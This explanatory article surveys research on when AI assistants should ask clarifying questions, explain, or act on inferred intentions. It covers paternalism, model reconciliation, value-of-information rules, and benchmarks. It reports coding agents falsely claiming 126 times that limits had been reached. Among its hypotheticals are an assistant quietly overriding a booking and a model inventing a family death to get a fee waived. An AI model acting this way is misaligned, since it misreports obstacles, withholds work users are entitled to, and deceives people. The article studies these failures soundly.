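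Overriding can also be paternalistic, meaning that the assistant interferes with someone's choice for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, it is acceptable to pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought others should warn them and let them decide. By this standard, the tea robot does nothing wrong in leaving the ladder alone once the user has said that it doesn't matter. An assistant that quietly changes a hotel booking is harder to defend, because it usually has time to warn the user.

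*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. An assistant that corrects the traveller's mistake about cancellation departs from the instruction to follow the intention. If it chose a hotel without a bar because it thought the traveller drank too much, it would be putting their interests, as it saw them, ahead of their intentions. The objection from paternalism is much stronger in that case.

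The simplest precaution is for the assistant to say what it has inferred. It could tell the traveller, "You said 'for now', but I can't cancel the cheapest room. I've reserved one that you can cancel, for $12 more." The traveller can then easily correct a wrong guess, because the assistant chose a booking that it could undo. If it had to choose between two non-refundable rooms, it would need to state its guess before booking.

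### Explaining the mismatch

The assistant can try to correct the user's mistake instead of acting on a theory about it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for robots whose best plan looks wrong to the user because the user has a different model of what the robot can do. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and gives the user the facts that make the plan look right. The robot could instead switch to a plan that already makes sense to the user, but that plan may be worse or impossible.

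In the paper's example, a robot has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. It plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, but the user doesn't understand why it tucks. The robot could list every difference between its model and the user's, but the list might be very long. Instead, it looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the user's model. Here the user only needs to learn that moving requires a tucked arm.

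A short explanation can stop convincing the user once they learn more. If the user finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. A longer explanation that included both facts would prevent this, and no further facts about the robot could then make the plan look wrong. This matters for the worry about paternalism, because a user given only the shortest explanation may agree to a plan and then change their mind if they learned more.

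Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on planning problems with simulated users. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanation needed two or three facts, and the more durable kind needed three to five. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, even the shortest explanation needed four or five. Search time also grows quickly with the number of differences. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

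These explanations are true by design, because each correction has to match the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a robot could deceive people with false explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be several equally short explanations that people don't find equally useful. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the user more control. The user asks why the robot didn't do something else, and the planner treats the question as a new constraint on the plan.

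Bringing the user's beliefs into line with the robot's model doesn't guarantee that they're true, since the robot may be mistaken. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this in principle, since the user may reject an explanation and negotiate. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that lets the user correct the robot, a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records of which objects it knows, which ones it can see and which actions are possible. It then explains the mismatch, without needing a full model of the user's beliefs. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!", and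 the robot changes its record.

In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system was always right when the problem was that the robot hadn't located an object. It was right 79% of the time when an action's precondition was missing. Some errors in these cases came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, and adding a dictionary raised the figure to 92%. Its suggestions for fixing a problem were right 78% of the time. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users find the system helpful. The robot also accepts a user's correction about a door without checking it, so it would accept a wrong one too.

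### Asking about the mistake

An assistant that isn't sure what the user believes can ask before it explains or changes anything. Chen and colleagues argue that conversation with the user should be the primary and ultimate source of information about what the user wants, at least for agents that help people change their habits. Past behaviour is a poor guide for such an agent, because the user wants to behave differently. They also hope that talking openly will make manipulation less likely, since manipulation works by getting around a person's reasoning.

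In their example, John tells an exercise agent that he doesn't like his schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, and only wants more variety, such as swimming. An agent that acted on its first guess might have reduced his exercise or lectured him about willpower.

But a clarifying question doesn't help if it takes the user's mistake for granted, as the agent's question did in a third of the flawed coding sessions. For example, asking which version of the package to reinstall would not help the user whose program is running in the wrong environment. The agent would have to ask why the user thinks the package is missing, or check for itself.

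## When an assistant should ask and when it should act

Every question interrupts somebody, and people usually hand a task to an assistant to save time. Researchers who want assistants to ask more and those who want them to ask less accept the same rule in principle. An assistant should ask only if the answer could change what it does, and only if the expected improvement (the expected value of information described earlier) is greater than the cost of asking. When a single question would settle the matter, the rule becomes

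ask if (probability that the best guess is wrong) × (loss if it is wrong) > (cost of asking)

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that our traveller wants the hotel near the conference, and the wrong hotel would cost them $200. Asking is worth $20 (10% of $200), so the assistant should ask unless the traveller would pay more than that to avoid the interruption. If the assistant is 60% sure that they want an aisle seat, and the right seat is worth only $3 more to them than the wrong one, asking is worth $1.20 (40% of $3), and the assistant should probably pick a seat without asking.

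The disagreement is about how much a question inconveniences the traveller and how likely the assistant is to guess correctly. Answering takes a few seconds if the traveller is watching the screen. If they have gone to bed, the assistant may stop at its first question and the fare may go up before they wake. If the assistant reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the hotel question is really worth $60.

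In *SWE-chat*, a study of how people use AI coding agents, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) suspect that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. *CONTRA* (2026) describes the opposite fault, where coding agents may ask about things the user has already specified or that are irrelevant to the task.

### Acting when every answer leads to the same choice

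In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li and colleagues avoid both numbers with a rule that depends only on what is possible:

- **Act** if at least one action is right under every preference the user might still have.
- **Ask** if each possible preference has a right action but no action is right under all of them.
- **Relax**, meaning propose the cheapest permitted change to the requirements, if no action satisfies them.

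Suppose three friends will choose between apartments A and B by majority vote, and the assistant doesn't know which one Cleo prefers. If the other two both prefer A, then A wins either way and the assistant doesn't need to ask. If they disagree, Cleo's vote decides, so the assistant has to ask. If neither apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting time, the assistant should propose a change, such as paying $50 more or accepting ten more minutes on the train.

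The same reasoning applies when a group hasn't said how to combine its members' preferences. If option A wins the vote and has the shortest total commute, nobody has to decide which criterion should count.

Li and colleagues turned the rule into a test with 4,320 problems about apartments, meetings, dividing objects and matching two groups of people. A program works out the right decision for each problem. The problems come in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty, but one calls for a question or a changed requirement and the other calls for simply acting. An assistant that never simply acted could therefore get at most half of the decisions right, and never both in a pair.

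OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of cases and got both cases right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should simply have acted. Its error rate was about 14% on those problems and under 1% on the ones that needed a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems where it should have acted.

Part of the trouble was the way the test asked for answers. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra half of the problems again with clearer instructions:

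| Instructions | Right decision | Right decision with acceptable content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.59% | 50.79% |
| Exact format for the answer | 94.58% | 94.40% |
| Exact format plus supporting evidence | 97.59% | 97.45% |

The 50.79% result reflects the test more than the model. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to propose a changed requirement on all 720 problems in the full test that called for one. But it never put the resulting action where the checking program looked for it, and the original instructions did not consistently specify where that was.

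More surprisingly, clearer instructions also improved the decisions. In the last row, the model had to write down evidence such as the best action under each possible preference. The rule requires comparing these actions, so the instruction may have stopped the model from asking just because something was missing. But once the format was clear, reminding the model that it could ask or propose a change made little difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved with each step in the table.

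The rule can lead an assistant to ask questions of little value, because it ignores how likely each possibility is and how much is at stake. Of the three flights in the discussion of minimax regret, B is best if w, the traveller's weight on cheapness, is 0.3, and A is best if w is 0.9. If the assistant knows only that w is one of these two values, the rule requires it to ask, even if only one traveller in a thousand has a w of 0.9. In that case, the answer would be worth just 0.0008 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

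A designer can relax the rule to accept any flight nearly as good as the best. If "nearly" means within 0.3, flight C is acceptable in both cases, so the assistant can book it without asking. The test problems also list the remaining possibilities, whereas a real assistant has to think of them itself.

### How asking can make an answer worse

Real models don't always take the best action after getting an answer, so asking can hurt even when it takes no time or effort. The formula for the expected value of information leaves out this risk because it assumes that the assistant takes the best action after each answer. Such an assistant would lose nothing by asking a question that took no time or effort, since it could always ignore the answer.

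Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, ranging from mathematics to social situations. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain. The models first gave a generic reply. In a separate run, they could ask questions for up to five turns before replying. The researchers graded each reply on every preference, weighted the grades by importance, and put the total on a scale:

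score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic reply) / (fit with full knowledge − fit of generic reply)

A negative score means the generic reply suited the user better. Of the 210 combinations of a model and a problem set, 61 (29%) had negative scores.

Bose and colleagues, who developed the CAPE system described earlier, cite this as 29% of elicitation attempts, and the original abstract uses similar words. But each of the 210 scores is an average over many conversations, so the 29% doesn't show how often individual conversations went badly. Six of the 61 negative scores were within one point of zero.

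A truthful answer can lead to a worse reply. In an invented example, a patient gives reassurance a weight of 0.6 and plain language 0.4. The generic reply earns 4 out of 5 for reassurance and 3 for plain language, or 3.6 overall. The model asks about jargon, learns that the patient wants plain language, and rewrites everything in short, blunt sentences. The new reply earns 5 for plain language but 2 for reassurance, or 3.2 overall. If a reply written with full knowledge would earn 4.6, the score is −40.

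PrefDisco calls this over-correction, because the model changes parts of the reply that were already fine. It also attributes the problem to models asking too few questions. They asked about 1.5 on average, and scores tended to be higher when they asked more. But when the models had to ask two, four or eight questions, longer conversations still made the fit worse on mathematics and science problems, while improving it on social ones.

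Trying to suit the user also made the models' answers less accurate. They got 65.2% of problems right with a generic reply, 61.8% when they knew all the user's preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask, so most of the loss came from accommodating the preferences rather than asking about them. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics problems makes models rely on a few standard methods, so they struggle when a beginner needs a solution without calculus.

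The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use answers better. The simulated users also answered each question without volunteering anything else. Still, to learn whether an assistant should ask more questions, a developer has to compare its final replies with the ones it would have given without asking.

### Training a model to ask under a limit

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to make good use of a limited number of questions. It uses image generation because requests for images nearly always leave things out, and because a very detailed description of a photograph can serve as a complete record of what a user wants. Each round of training has four steps.

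1. One language model splits the description into separate details, such as the colour of a car. The program then hides between 1 and 15 of them, with important details more likely to go.
2. Another model writes the remaining details up as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. The simulated user knows the whole description but answers only what the assistant asks.
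4. The assistant writes a description for the image generator, and a judge model checks which of the hidden details it contains.

The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered. The assistant holds 32 conversations about each request, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If the average is 40% and one conversation recovers six details out of ten, its credit is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2. Details that the assistant could guess without asking tend to raise every score in the group, so they add little to any conversation's credit.

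On new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2% with the same number of questions. Without any questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its ability to guess.

Training helped less with deciding when to stop. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, it tended to stop too soon and recovered fewer of those details. This is unsurprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training and the reward didn't penalize extra questions. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the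 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

In a later test, 76 people used the model trained with patient users. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then had the image generated.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
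| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row uses a standard measure of similarity and compares the final image with one made from the participant's first prompt. The gain nearly doubled but was small in both cases. People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more, so counting questions alone would overstate how much effort they saved. Pranav M R and colleagues did not measure how demanding people found the conversations.

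These participants knew exactly what they wanted, like the Minecraft players copying a blueprint, but other users may want the assistant to make some decisions. The study also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show how the model would perform against a larger one that was only given good instructions.

### How often coding agents ask

The best evidence from everyday use comes from programming. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents recorded. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed.

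A question would not have prevented all of these objections, since some were about bugs, such as crashes, that no answer about the user's preferences would have fixed. But if a question could have prevented even one objection in ten, Claude Code would have had reason to ask more than twice as often. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the users' messages, and developers who volunteer to have their sessions recorded may not be typical.

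Anthropic's own study, however, found that Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, as The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

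Baumann and colleagues note that their own rate of questions is much lower. Part of the gap is probably because the 16.4% covers only the hardest goals, while their figure covers every turn, and half of all turns last about 20 seconds or less. The two studies also had different users.

Not all of these questions are about what the user wants. *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, Darwin AI's summary of the Anthropic study, reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops offered a choice between approaches and only 13% were to clarify a vague request. Some questions mainly offer a way to finish. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a case study of a person working with coding agents to make low-level code run faster, 24 of the agents' 35 structured questions included an option to accept the current state or stop.

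In the same project, the agents claimed 126 times in their messages that something was impossible or had reached its limit. The large improvements came after the person questioned such a limit or directed the agent to a different part of the system, never after the person supplied missing information. In that project, at least, saying yes to "shall we stop here?" could have been worse than not answering.

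A raw count of questions can therefore make an agent look more careful than it is. The study of mistaken requests also found that an agent can ask for clarification and still keep the user's mistake. It is more useful to measure, as *CONTRA* does, whether the agent asks the questions that matter and leaves out the rest. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, wrote several programs for the same request and asked about differences in their behavior, but it still asked many unnecessary questions. CONTRA checks whether each candidate question would change how the program behaves, then uses the user's answers to choose the next question or stop. In tests with four models, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than the other methods did.

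### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

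The version of 29 October 2026 gives more examples. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi writes that a model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision.

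Several of the examples fit the rule about the value of a question. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant, then ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it orders. The possible harm is severe and the question takes seconds. OpenAI also has a privacy reason for asking, which the formula leaves out. Adding the note without asking would probably match what they want, but it would give the restaurant private medical information without the user's permission.

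In another example, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that if this user later orders a chocolate lava cake, the model should ask one question and place the order if they confirm. If they order cupcakes for their child's class, it should ask nothing, presumably because that order isn't impulsive.

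The model can also act on a guess and make it easy to correct, like the hotel booking that the traveller could cancel. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned liking predictable hours. The model may use that preference without asking again, as long as it tells the user and lets them change it.

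thezvi objects that the right answer in many of the new examples is too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The examples do leave out the numbers that people disagree about. Almost anyone would ask about a severe allergy, but the examples don't show how sure a model should be before it books a $200 hotel for someone who is asleep.

In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the user can settle part of this in advance. Before booking anything, the model proposes limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. It can act within those limits without asking about each purchase, but it must never exceed them, even if doing so would help the user. If the only suitable trip costs $4,050, the model has to propose a higher budget, as the apartment rule would also require.

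The same applies when a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, and the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they are willing to pay.
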